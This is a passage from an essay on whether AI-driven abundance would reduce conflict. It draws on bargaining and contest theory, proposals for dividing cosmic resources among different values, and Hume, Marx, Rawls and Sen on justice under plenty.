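A party that expects AI to make it dominant is in A's position. It has little reason to sign a binding even split today because it can get better terms by stalling for a year. If it does sign, its rival has little reason to trust it to keep the deal, and may turn to the extreme measures that Drexler fears from a state that thinks it is losing.

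Growth makes this problem worse in one way and better in another. Powell's condition contains only chances and fractions, so with linear values a larger total every year changes nothing. But when most of the growth lies ahead, A can no longer pay B enough in advance to make up for a broken promise. Everything A owns this year might be a thousandth of what the two will divide next year.

The other effect favours the abundance argument. Powell's sums treat a coin toss for 0.8 as equal to a certain 0.4, but a party whose wants level off would prefer the certain 0.4. Suppose B's wants follow the curve *c*/(*c*+1) in the years after the shift. With a total of one unit, the war is worth 0.222 to B and the bad peace 0.219, so B narrowly prefers to fight. With a total of 1,000 units, B's choice is between a certain 280 and a coin toss between 800 and nothing. The peace is then worth 0.996 and the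 war 0.499, so B would choose war only if it were very angry.

But A leaves B those 280 units only because B could still resist, with a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. If AI let A win for certain and without damage, A could keep the whole total, and B's share would depend on A's goodwill. A might well be generous when sharing would mean giving up so little, but B would have to rely on that generosity and would again have a reason to attack early.

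A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength or giving some of it to others. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since other powers expected gains of their own when one gained territory. An AI leader might likewise share computing power with its rivals. But because AI chips are a source of strength, they are awkward to bargain over, as a deal that divides them also changes who will be stronger in the next negotiation. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example of territory with this property.

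History suggests that fear of a rising rival makes war more likely but is not usually enough to start one. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power and took serious risks because of it, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear probably combined with other causes, such as hidden information.

### What rivals spend on winning

Most competitors in AI aren't choosing between war and peace. They are deciding how much to spend on getting ahead. The standard model of that choice comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two players compete for a prize worth *V*, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A's expected payoff is

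*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A keeps spending until one more unit of effort raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. B does the same, so in equilibrium each spends *V*/4, and their combined effort is worth half the prize. Each ends up with *V*/4 on average, whereas splitting the prize without a contest would have given each *V*/2.

With linear payoffs, if the prize grows from 1 to 1,000, each side's effort grows from 0.25 to 250, so abundance doesn't make the contest any less intense.

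Several things make the waste worse. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent Seeking Contests* sets out a general version in which each side's effort is raised to a power *R*. The higher *R* is, the more reliably the bigger spender wins. For *R* up to 2, each side spends *RV*/4, so at *R* = 2 their combined spending equals *V*, the value of the prize. A race in which a small lead in AI research speeds up the next round of research would have a high *R*. Extra competitors also increase total spending. With *R* = 1, four players together spend three-quarters of the prize's value. In laboratory experiments cited in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests*, people often spend more than the theory predicts.

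The standard contest model, however, gives the loser nothing, which Dickson and colleagues consider a poor description of many real contests. If the winner gets 60% and the runner-up 40%, each is sure of at least 40% and they compete only for the remaining 20%. Each then spends a twentieth of the total instead of a quarter. Guaranteeing the runner-up a share could therefore do more to slow a race than a larger prize would.

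Rivals also put less effort into competing when their wants can be satisfied. Suppose each side already owns one unit and the winner adds the prize to it. When the prize grows from 1 to 1,000, effort rises a thousandfold with linear values, about tenfold with logarithmic values and threefold with the levelling-off curve. A side whose secure holdings already cover everything it wants has no reason to compete.

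These figures assume that the contest uses up something that abundance doesn't make more plentiful, such as soldiers' lives. If the rivals fight using their growing wealth instead, the calming effect can disappear. Suppose A and B each securely own a quarter of everything and compete for the other half. If both value wealth logarithmically, each spends about 36% of its secure share, whether the total is 4 units or 4,000. A richer government benefits less from each extra unit it wins, but it also gives up less value with each unit it spends on robots and data centres.

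Competitors in an AI race can also try to get ahead by skipping safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the danger can restrain firms, which race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high.

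Theories of contests with several rounds have long predicted that a player who falls behind becomes discouraged and tries less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a two-player race made participants more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Both can be true, because someone who has given up on winning by hard work may still gamble. We can't infer from an idealised game how a government would behave, but the result suggests that whoever is behind in a race should be watched as closely as the leader.

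### What would make a deal hold

*Mapping Positive Visions* lists other conditions that defenders of the abundance argument add. Defence has to take fewer resources than attack, and nobody can be allowed to get decisively ahead before the means of cooperation are in place. Those means include AI agents that can negotiate and enforce agreements using few resources.

Cheap defence matters because of what Fearon calls the problem of the two gunslingers. Each would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peace can hold if striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. Good defences reduce the advantage of striking first. They also stop a rival from turning growing wealth into a growing chance of conquest, which keeps the Δ in Powell's condition small.

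*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* claims that this kind of stability is possible even between parties with very unequal resources. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) explains how it might work. States would use AI to design and build huge numbers of defensive systems while checking what the other side was building. A defensive weapon wouldn't have to beat an offensive one of the same cost if defensive weapons were far more numerous. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that states have least to fear from each other when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to make that distinction much easier to verify.

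This plan is somewhat circular, because the states need to agree on inspections and on which weapons to build before they have the defences that would make agreements safe. If one side finished its defences first, it could attack with less fear of retaliation. Drexler proposes small steps that build confidence, which could work if neither side's power is changing quickly, but AI may well change it quickly.

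*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives another reason for doubt. Defenders have to protect computer networks, public health and physical infrastructure all at once while obeying the law. An attacker can break the law and may need to succeed in only one of these areas.

In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann (2026) nevertheless guesses that the world favours defence, partly because fighting wastes effort that could go into expansion when the universe is full of unclaimed resources. Ammann treats this as an empirical question and says the main thing that would defeat the plan is one actor gaining a decisive advantage. Ammann assumes gradual progress with several developers near the front, and concedes that the essay may be of little help if AI takes off suddenly.

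The hope is that AI agents will lower transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing them. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues that these costs block many deals that would benefit everyone. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street, and each truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay or take another route. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, would replace most lawsuits.

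Agents like these could help rivals prove strength they would otherwise keep hidden. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that prove one fact without revealing others, and Ammann adds secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors. If Japan could have proved the quality of its army in 1904 without exposing its plan, Russia might have offered more.

They help less with broken promises. Krier says that his system needs a state to enforce contracts, and that whoever holds political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. He hopes that public records and automated audits would deter abuse. That may work inside a country with courts and elections. But two nuclear powers have no court to enforce a treaty between them, so an audit could expose a violation without fixing it.

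A reader commenting on Ammann's essay points to a more radical remedy in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the United States and China jointly design an AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. This would address the commitment problem directly, because keeping the promise would no longer depend on what A wanted later. But both governments would have to trust the design, and they would have to hand over real power before either felt strong enough to refuse.

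### The scramble before abundance

All of these arrangements take time to build. *Mapping Positive Visions* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, while AI is advancing quickly and the tools for cooperation are unfinished. It suggests this period may be the most dangerous.

The models above support that worry. The parties would already know how much there was to win, so they would have a reason to spend heavily on winning it. But they would not yet have the wealth that might make them content with a smaller share, or that a leader could use to compensate a rival in advance. Promises would also be least credible during this period, since nobody would know who would be strongest in two years. Someone who expects a thousandfold expansion may therefore compete harder at this stage than a sceptic would.

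The survey's other objection is that voluntary deals can make everyone better off while leaving the rich as far ahead as before. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who owns what before bargaining starts, and that a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash.

Ammann offers a more cheerful view of inequality. If Alice has two units, Bob has one, and both double their holdings every year, Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but Bob always has as much as Alice had a year earlier.

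That is a fair reply about living standards, since few people would start a war to get next year's medicine now. But Alice's lead matters more in a contest for power. If both put the same fraction of their resources into a Tullock contest, she has a two-in-three chance of winning, however rich they both become. If the doubling stops because there is nothing left to claim, Bob never catches up. According to the survey, Alice may also use her head start to lock in advantages, in which case Bob's growth won't help him. Bob has good reason to object before he signs, so an unequal start threatens both the agreement and its fairness.

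In 2026, AI developers talk about shared gains more readily than about how to divide them. According to *Mapping Positive Visions*, the leaders of the top AI companies mostly describe a future in which AI cures cancer and solves energy, and leave power and governance for later. Their companies still compete closely, and Ammann counts at least three that take turns having the best model. Roughly 1,300 employees have signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress, which suggests they don't expect the promise of abundance to slow the race on its own. Some public money is going into the tools that a settlement would need. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme for ARIA, a British government research funder, on AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. But helping people make everyday deals is much easier than persuading a leading company or country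 to give up its lead, and so far the talk of shared gains has not removed the reasons for wanting to be first.

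## Dividing cosmic resources among different values

If AI opens up the rest of the reachable universe, resources would grow by far more than a thousandfold. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are within reach. They assume that probes can cross intergalactic space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and copy themselves on arrival, and that no one else lives there. Over the remaining life of the universe, those stars could support roughly 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds. Even with the lower star estimate, an equal division would give every person alive today more than 100 million stars.

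At a cosmic scale, almost anything a person might want for herself, her family or her church would use almost none of the available resources. Whether people with different values could share the stars peacefully depends largely on how many of them want as many stars as they can get.

### A tiny share for every modest value

Bostrom and colleagues call a future "epsilon-magnanimous" if a wide range of satiable values each get the tiny share of resources they need. This covers only values that hardly anyone objects to except because of the resources they would use. The name comes from epsilon, the Greek letter mathematicians use for a quantity that can be as small as you like but not zero.

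One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. This would have cost about $304 trillion a year, far more than the whole world produced. It would cost 5% of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. That growth would take about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects output to double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. After the thousandfold expansion in Drexler's diagrams, the same income for everybody would cost less than half a percent of output.

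Growth on this scale also means that a small share of generosity can do much more good. A poor state that spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid does little more good than one that spends nothing. If a state is so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, the first 0.1% does most of the good, and raising the share to 10% might not matter much. Bostrom and colleagues therefore care less about raising the average level of altruism than about making sure it isn't zero.

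Their planner, who permits factory farming until society can afford to stop it, illustrates the same point. Suppose humane meat would cost each consumer an extra $1,000 a year, and the planner would give up 1% of everyone's income to spare the animals. She ends factory farming once the average income passes $100,000. A planner with a tenth of her concern does so at $1 million, one with a hundredth does so at $10 million, and only a planner with no concern at all never does.

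The example works because the extra cost stays at $1,000 while incomes rise. If richer people eat more meat, the cost rises too, and the planner may never act. So far, growth has made things worse for farm animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought point out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900 but was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Bostrom and colleagues could reply that incomes haven't yet risen nearly far enough, and they might be right, but the past century of growth doesn't support them.

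The restriction to values that nobody directly opposes excludes more values than it seems to. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a very rich society could help wild animals and reduce their suffering. Someone who thinks people should leave wild nature alone objects to the help itself rather than its cost, and she will have to put up with more of it as it gets cheaper.

Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to reach an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over what happens, or one overwhelmingly powerful actor could care at least slightly about a wide range of things. The second way depends entirely on that actor's character.

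### Whether wealth makes people generous

Most people care at least a little about others. If their desire to spend on themselves levels off before their desire to help others, they should eventually spend most of an enormous fortune on altruistic aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this will happen, partly because billionaires give away only about 6% of their estimated income.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. MacAskill (2025), in the collected edition of *Better Futures*, notes that billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, so their gifts may be 20–50% of what they actually spend. The estimate of their total giving also depends on the assumption that someone with $5 billion gives away the same proportion of their wealth as someone with $50 million. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's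 wealth, so the calculation attributes about a quarter of the gifts to them. It therefore can't show whether people become more generous as they get richer.

Comparing billionaires with people of ordinary means is more useful. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the argument by MacAskill, billionaires give away a barely larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does, despite being several orders of magnitude richer. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give proportionally less.

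This weakens the hope that people will devote most of the cosmos to doing good. It is much more encouraging for epsilon-magnanimity, because even 1% of a vast fortune would pay for a great deal. But an average can hide the people who give nothing. Among 3,000 billionaires, the generous ones can make up for the rest, but nobody could make up for one person who controlled everything and gave nothing.

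### Buying what others care about less

People with unusual values needn't depend on generosity if they have something to trade. A rich collector could buy most of the Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the same to happen with moral aims. They call this moral trade, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for an exchange that makes the world better by each party's moral standards.

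In one example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. He agrees to recycle if she stops littering. If each concession takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 5 to the other person, both end up 4 units better off without changing each other's minds. Similarly, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in exchange for treating them well, as long as good treatment takes few resources.

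The largest trade they describe is between people with fairly ordinary values and total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The first group turns the Milky Way into a utopia that most people today would recognise, and the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies.

The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, less than a millionth of the reachable total, so the utilitarians would give up less than a millionth of what they want. They would prefer a fight to this deal only if they were more than 99.9999% sure of winning everything. The cousin in the inheritance example also had linear values, and he refused an even split when he had a 60% chance of winning. The utilitarians can settle because the other side has little interest in most of the resources they want.

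Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many such differences to persist in a technologically advanced society. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people will be more willing than others to wait for their goods. It may be impossible to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could sell its claim on that galaxy to a group more willing to take the risk.

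Groups can also gain by sharing resources instead of dividing them. Two views are "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they split their resources, each gets half of what it could have had with all of them. Each might get 90% if they instead create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

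A majority can still prevent a good trade by banning what the minority wants to buy. MacAskill compares this to the prohibition of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, even though a minority values them highly.

### When both sides want every star

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between groups with linear values. Two groups might each want to fill the universe with the best possible experiences but disagree about which experiences those are. Each could take half the universe. To do better than that, they would have to find a compromise experience that each group considers more than half as good as the one it thinks best.

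Such a compromise may not exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a few kinds of experience probably produce far more value per unit of resources than the rest, and that the vast majority produce less than half as much as the best. If so, a compromise chosen to please both groups will probably give each less value than it would get from an even split of the resources.

Groups whose values seem similar may have the least to offer each other. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia can strike a good bargain with either of them, but Annie and Bob can't do the same with each other because they have no way to worship both gods at the same time.

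It therefore matters how many people will have linear values. Few do today, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think those few are unusually altruistic. As a rough guess, if 1 in 100 people were altruistic in the relevant sense, 10 in 100 people with roughly linear values would be altruistic. The other 90 in 100 would want stars for other reasons, such as owning them or building shrines to themselves.

More people may come to have such values, some because they have satisfied all their other wants and others because they change their views after long reflection with AI's help. People who care about the distant future also tend to save, so their share of the world's wealth grows while others spend theirs. Life extension could have a similar effect. Bostrom and colleagues point out that someone who expects to be alive in a billion years has a personal reason to care about resources that take a billion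 years to reach.

### Bargaining before or after people get rich

A bargain made before people get rich may turn out very differently from one made afterwards. In the standard model of a fair bargain, named after the mathematician John Nash, the two sides agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

Suppose Maria and Tom are dividing 1,000 star systems. Maria wants one as a home for her descendants and values it at 100. Each additional system is worth only 0.01 to her, so all 1,000 would be worth about 110. Tom is a total utilitarian who values every system at 1. If they bargain while both have nothing, the Nash bargaining solution gives Maria one system and Tom 999. Maria gets 91% of the value she would get from having all 1,000, and Tom gets 99.9%.

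Now suppose they wait until Maria has her one system. She can't lose it, so they bargain only over the other 999. She wants these very little, but her interest in them is linear, like Tom's, so the Nash solution splits them equally. Maria rises from 91% to 95%, while Tom falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Economists call preferences like Maria's quasilinear. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that people with quasilinear preferences value some resource, usually money, linearly and can use it to pay one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with these preferences might get most of what they want if they bargained now, but would be harder to satisfy once they were rich.

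Uncertainty is another reason to bargain early. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence or where, so most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, much as they benefit from insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think the same applies to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. MacAskill adds that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. They may therefore be more willing to commit to a fair process now than once they know which side it favours.

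The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the speed of light as a limit on negotiation, since messages between galaxies take millions of years. MacAskill likewise imagines that most trading would happen before anyone settles space widely, so people would trade claims to places nobody has reached, as governments have done in treaties.

Early bargains have two weaknesses, however. First, Maria accepts one system in a thousand because she is afraid of ending up with none, so Tom can win her agreement by giving up very little, just as a buyer can get a poor farmer's land cheaply. Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that compromises of this kind are "necessarily weighted by power", whatever people think about fairness. Second, someone with no power at all, such as the girl in Azerbaijan, can't count on getting even one system.

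An early deal also has to last, but Maria will want to renegotiate once she is rich and secure. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligence will make contracts unbreakable, but the best terms would be available before that happens. Until then, Tom has to rely on Maria's promise or on laws that later generations may repeal.

### Making the world worse on purpose

People who know what others care about can trade with them, but they can also threaten them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Both outcomes are probably worse for Bob than if Alice had never existed.

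Abundance can make such threats easier to make. If giving a billion animals good lives takes very few resources, giving them terrible lives may too. A rich person who already has everything she wants could make such a threat with money she would never miss, though she would have less reason to. Someone with linear values is more likely to make one, because they can always use more resources.

Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. MacAskill imagines that carrying out threats uses up 1% of all resources. If harms and benefits count equally, the future loses about 2% of its value, half because those resources produce nothing good and half because they produce something bad. If harms count 100 times as much as benefits, the future is worse than nothing overall. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill estimates that harms like suffering should count around 4 to 10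 times as much, which would make the loss between 5% and 11%.

Threats can also do damage without being carried out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources by giving in to people who are more willing. Bob would be safer if he could commit to never giving in, because Alice would gain nothing by threatening him if she believed him. But she might doubt him and carry out her first threat to find out whether he meant it.

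A law against threats would be hard to write, though it seems like an obvious part of any thin framework. Most legal systems forbid threats of violence, and many contracts signed under duress are invalid. But Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he'll be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill suspects that nobody can draw the line objectively, and he and Moorhouse aren't sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. They say they haven't looked into the subject deeply. Few researchers publish on it, since explaining how threats work can make them more likely.

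### Ordinary lives nearby, boundless aims far away

*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay by Cleo Nardo, extends the Milky Way bargain to the whole future. Nardo divides human values into two clusters. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties, need limited resources, mostly close to Earth and fairly soon. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are linear in resources and give the distant future as much weight as the present. Most people hold some of each. In a stratified utopia, nearby resources serve the mundane values and distant galaxies serve the exotic ones.

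Nardo imagines this future as a set of shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people drive to school and work ordinary jobs, but extreme poverty and factory farming are gone. Further out are shells where people live for centuries, then shells where they have mechanical bodies, and then shells where they live in simulations. The outermost shell contains whatever arrangement of matter best serves humanity's most refined values, and there may be nobody there to experience it.

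Nardo also gives a bargaining example in which one side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other side values them the other way round. If they divide both kinds equally, each side gets 50.5. If each side takes the kind it prefers, each gets 100, which is the deal Nash bargaining selects.

Both sides in the example have linear values, so neither ever has enough, but they can still make a deal if they want different things. If each side values its preferred resources only twice as much as the other kind, trading gives each a third more value than an even split, rather than nearly twice as much. If they value both kinds equally, they gain nothing. The proposal therefore depends on how much people differ in the resources they prefer.

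Nardo gives a stratified utopia about a 5% chance of happening, based on four premises:

| Premise | Nardo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the people who value them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have similar influence when people divide the resources | 50% |
| By then, they still favour different resources | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives about a 17% chance that all three are true. On these numbers, a stratified utopia that came about would be more likely to collapse than to last. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and says that more thought could easily change the result.

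MacAskill gives a similar figure for a different quantity. He estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of the best that it could achieve. In Forethought's summary, he calls compromise between groups the most likely way to get close to the best future, but says it is far from guaranteed.

Nardo's third premise, that the two kinds of value will still favour different resources, matters most for the abundance argument. Some people are attached to particular places, and a believer who cares about Mecca or the Ganges won't accept a copy in another galaxy. But a person with mundane values might tell her AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would pursue distant resources that she has no use for. Competition for status could have the same effect if people tried to own more galaxies than each other. Nardo doubts that they would, because scarce property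 near Earth would be more expensive and so a better way to show off.

Aliens could reduce the resources available to humanity. Nardo cites a model by Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years, when humanity controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That is 0.000005% to 0.0015% of the 2 trillion galaxies in the observable universe, a thousand times less than the 0.005% to 1.5% given in the essay. Even 100,000 galaxies would probably be enough for mundane values, which need little beyond Earth and its surroundings, though Nardo worries that it might be too little.

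### What readers objected to

A commenter complained that Nardo had started with an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it. The essay describes each shell in detail but is vague about how anyone would get there. Nardo had argued that even a war might produce the same division, because each side would use up its forces defending the resources it cared about most, but the commenter expected the winner of a real war to take everything. In reply, Nardo accepted the criticism about working backwards and called the proposal a best bet for the most desirable future, given uncertainty about morality, with perhaps a 5–10% chance of happening.

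The same reader also pointed out that one person's utopia can horrify another. If one person sees wild nature as a place of horrific suffering, and another sees life in a fully AI-managed environment as torture, the reader argued, no division of the universe will satisfy both. Nardo replied that people horrified by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they should care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But Nardo had no good answer for someone who simply wants no suffering on Earth, and argued only that such people are rare.

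Nardo thought that disputes over sacred sites were more common. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. The reader wasn't persuaded that such conflicts are exceptional and said that somebody loses in any future. More philosophy won't settle their dispute, because it is about how many people hold such views, and neither of them had data on that.

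Another reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. Nardo thought this might be part of the bargain, and suggested that people could keep one traditional life on Earth while millions of copies of them lived in space. Giving up immortality on Earth would then affect only a tiny fraction of each person's copies. This would do little to satisfy people who don't regard their copies as themselves.

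Nardo would also keep people near Earth from learning about the outer shells, so that ordinary life could still feel meaningful. This conflicts with the idea that the settlement is legitimate because everyone agreed to it. The first generation might agree to the secrecy, but their grandchildren would live under terms nobody had told them about. Nardo recognises that this would be unjust to these descendants, since people further out would have better lives by most standards, and suggests moving them outwards when they die if they would want that on reflection.

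### Everyone needs Earth first

Any expedition to distant galaxies has to start from here. In the first decades, a utilitarian who wants those galaxies needs the same factories, energy and computing power as a nationalist who has no interest in space, so the two may fight over these resources even if their long-term goals differ. Nardo argues that each side would defend only what it cares about most, but both would have to start by defending the same things.

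If only one group had linear values, it could solve the problem by waiting. A delay of a century matters little to people planning for billions of years, so they could let everyone else use the solar system's resources first and build their probes later with whatever was left.

A second group with linear values would make waiting dangerous. Suppose one group wants to fill the galaxies with happy minds and another wants to fill them with monuments to its founder. Each year the first group waits gives the second a head start, so both will immediately want as much of Earth's industry as they can get. People with ordinary values would then be caught in a race for things they don't want.

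Like the cousin in the inheritance example, these two groups are no more willing to settle when the total is larger. Rivalry therefore ends most easily when a large majority has satiable values and only one group wants as many stars as possible. The majority can then keep everything it cares about while that group gives up almost nothing. If there are several such groups, the majority can still be satisfied, but the groups will keep competing for the rest.

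People with satiable values might be able to prevent that competition, since they have nearly all the power today. They could refuse to let anyone launch probes until the groups that want the galaxies agree on how to divide them and renounce threats. But they have little to gain from distant galaxies, so they may not bother to set these conditions until one group already controls the launch sites.

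## What political philosophy says plenty leaves in dispute

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that enough plenty would remove the need for justice, by which he mostly meant respect for property. He thought people needed rules about property because they care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and because there are too few of the goods that one person can take from another. If either condition disappeared, so would the need for rules. He pointed out that married couples stop keeping track of whose things are whose, and that nobody owns the air, although everyone needs it.

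In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined a world where the weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes and wild plants provide delicious food. Nobody there would bother to call anything "mine", because a person who lost it could reach for another just as good. Extreme want also suspends the rules of property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever might save him. People need these rules between the two extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more of them.

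If Hume is right, abundance could do even more than the abundance argument suggests, since people with enough of everything wouldn't need even a thin framework for sharing it. But his condition is very demanding. Everyone must have whatever their "most voracious appetites can want", which is possible only if those wants have a limit. In the *Treatise*, Hume calls the desire to acquire possessions "insatiable, perpetual, universal", and he treats the golden age of plenty as a poet's fiction. Even a thousandfold expansion of resources wouldn't satisfy anyone who values each additional unit as much as the last.

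Plenty of one thing may also fail to prevent disputes if people want it as a means to something scarce. Hume notes that defenders of free seas relied on the fact that ships don't use up the water. But the profits of navigation were limited, and he thought this was why anyone had ever claimed to own an ocean.

### Disagreement without scarcity

In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his notes on a German socialist manifesto of 1875, Karl Marx described two phases of communist society. In the first, workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and exchange them for goods that took as much labour to make. Marx saw that this would leave a worker with several children poorer than an equally productive worker with none. Only in the second phase, when wealth flowed "more abundantly", could people contribute what they could and take what they needed.

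Marx was impatient with people who asked what a fair distribution would be. Capitalists thought the existing distribution was fair, socialists had conflicting ideas about what was fair, and he believed distribution followed from who owned the land and the factories.

In *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995) accused Marxists of using plenty as a "technological fix" to avoid questions about justice. He argued that they had never fully rejected the principle of self-ownership, under which people are entitled to full private property in themselves and their abilities. Defenders of capitalism rely on the same principle. If a gifted surgeon owns her abilities, she can object when others take her earnings to make everyone equal. With unlimited wealth, nobody would have to take anything from her, so Marxists could have equality without deciding whether her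 objection was sound.

Kandiyali's *What Makes Communism Possible* quotes Cohen's ecological reason for giving up on plenty as a fix. Cohen thought wealth would never be so abundant that nobody had to give up something they wanted because of what other people wanted. Someone who expects AI to open up the resources of the solar system might dismiss this reason. But the complaint that relying on plenty avoids the question of justice would still apply if plenty came late or reached some people long before others. In the meantime, people would have to decide who got what, and those who had relied on plenty would have no principle for deciding.

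Kandiyali thinks Cohen misread Marx, who also expected people to come to want to work for its own sake. On this reading, people fulfil themselves by providing what others need, and they can live by Marx's slogan if production is reasonably high, even if it is not limitless. If Kandiyali is right, Marx was relying mainly on a change in what people want. Hume thought that enough benevolence would make property unnecessary without any increase in goods. Economic growth does not guarantee that people will come to want such work or become more benevolent.

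The American philosopher John Rawls kept much of Hume's account. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he included moderate scarcity among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people need principles for settling their claims. But he gave equal weight to people's different life plans and their different religious, philosophical and political beliefs. This disagreement became central to his later work. *Political Liberalism* (1993) opens with the question, quoted by Kandiyali, of how a just society can last when its citizens hold "reasonable though incompatible" religious, philosophical and moral views. Poverty isn't part of the question. Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully would keep reaching different conclusions, and there is no obvious reason why wealth would stop them.

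Two groups that disagree about how to educate children can build two schools if they have enough money. But if they disagree about whether anyone in the country may help a dying patient end her life, the law can't both allow it and forbid it. More wealth wouldn't change that, because neither law takes many resources. The groups could divide the country in two, but that would satisfy only those who don't mind what happens on the other side of the border.

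Hume would probably have worried less about this than Rawls did. He wrote in the *Treatise* that once people had settled the rules of property, "little or nothing" would remain to be done to bring about harmony. He thought that vanity draws people together and that envy and revenge arise only occasionally. This is surprising from someone who knew the history of England's civil wars so well. Hume mentions sectarians of that period who believed that only saints should inherit the earth. That was a claim about who should own property, and greater abundance would not have settled it.

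Rawls shows that people can have conflicting claims without being poor, but not how many such conflicts there are or whether anyone would fight over them. Some moral disputes do depend on cost, as with the planner who ends factory farming once society can afford it.

### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that even a very modest respect for individual liberty can conflict with Pareto improvement. His example has one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

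Prude would like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it. The worst outcome for Lewd is that nobody reads it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

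Now try to rank the three outcomes for the two of them together.

1. The choice between "nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" concerns only what Prude reads, so a liberal leaves it to him. He prefers that nobody reads it.
2. The choice between "nobody reads it" and "Lewd reads it" concerns only what Lewd reads. He prefers to read it.
3. Both of them would rather that Prude read it than that Lewd did, so moving from "Lewd reads it" to "Prude reads it" is a Pareto improvement.

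Put together, these steps give

Lewd reads it > nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it,

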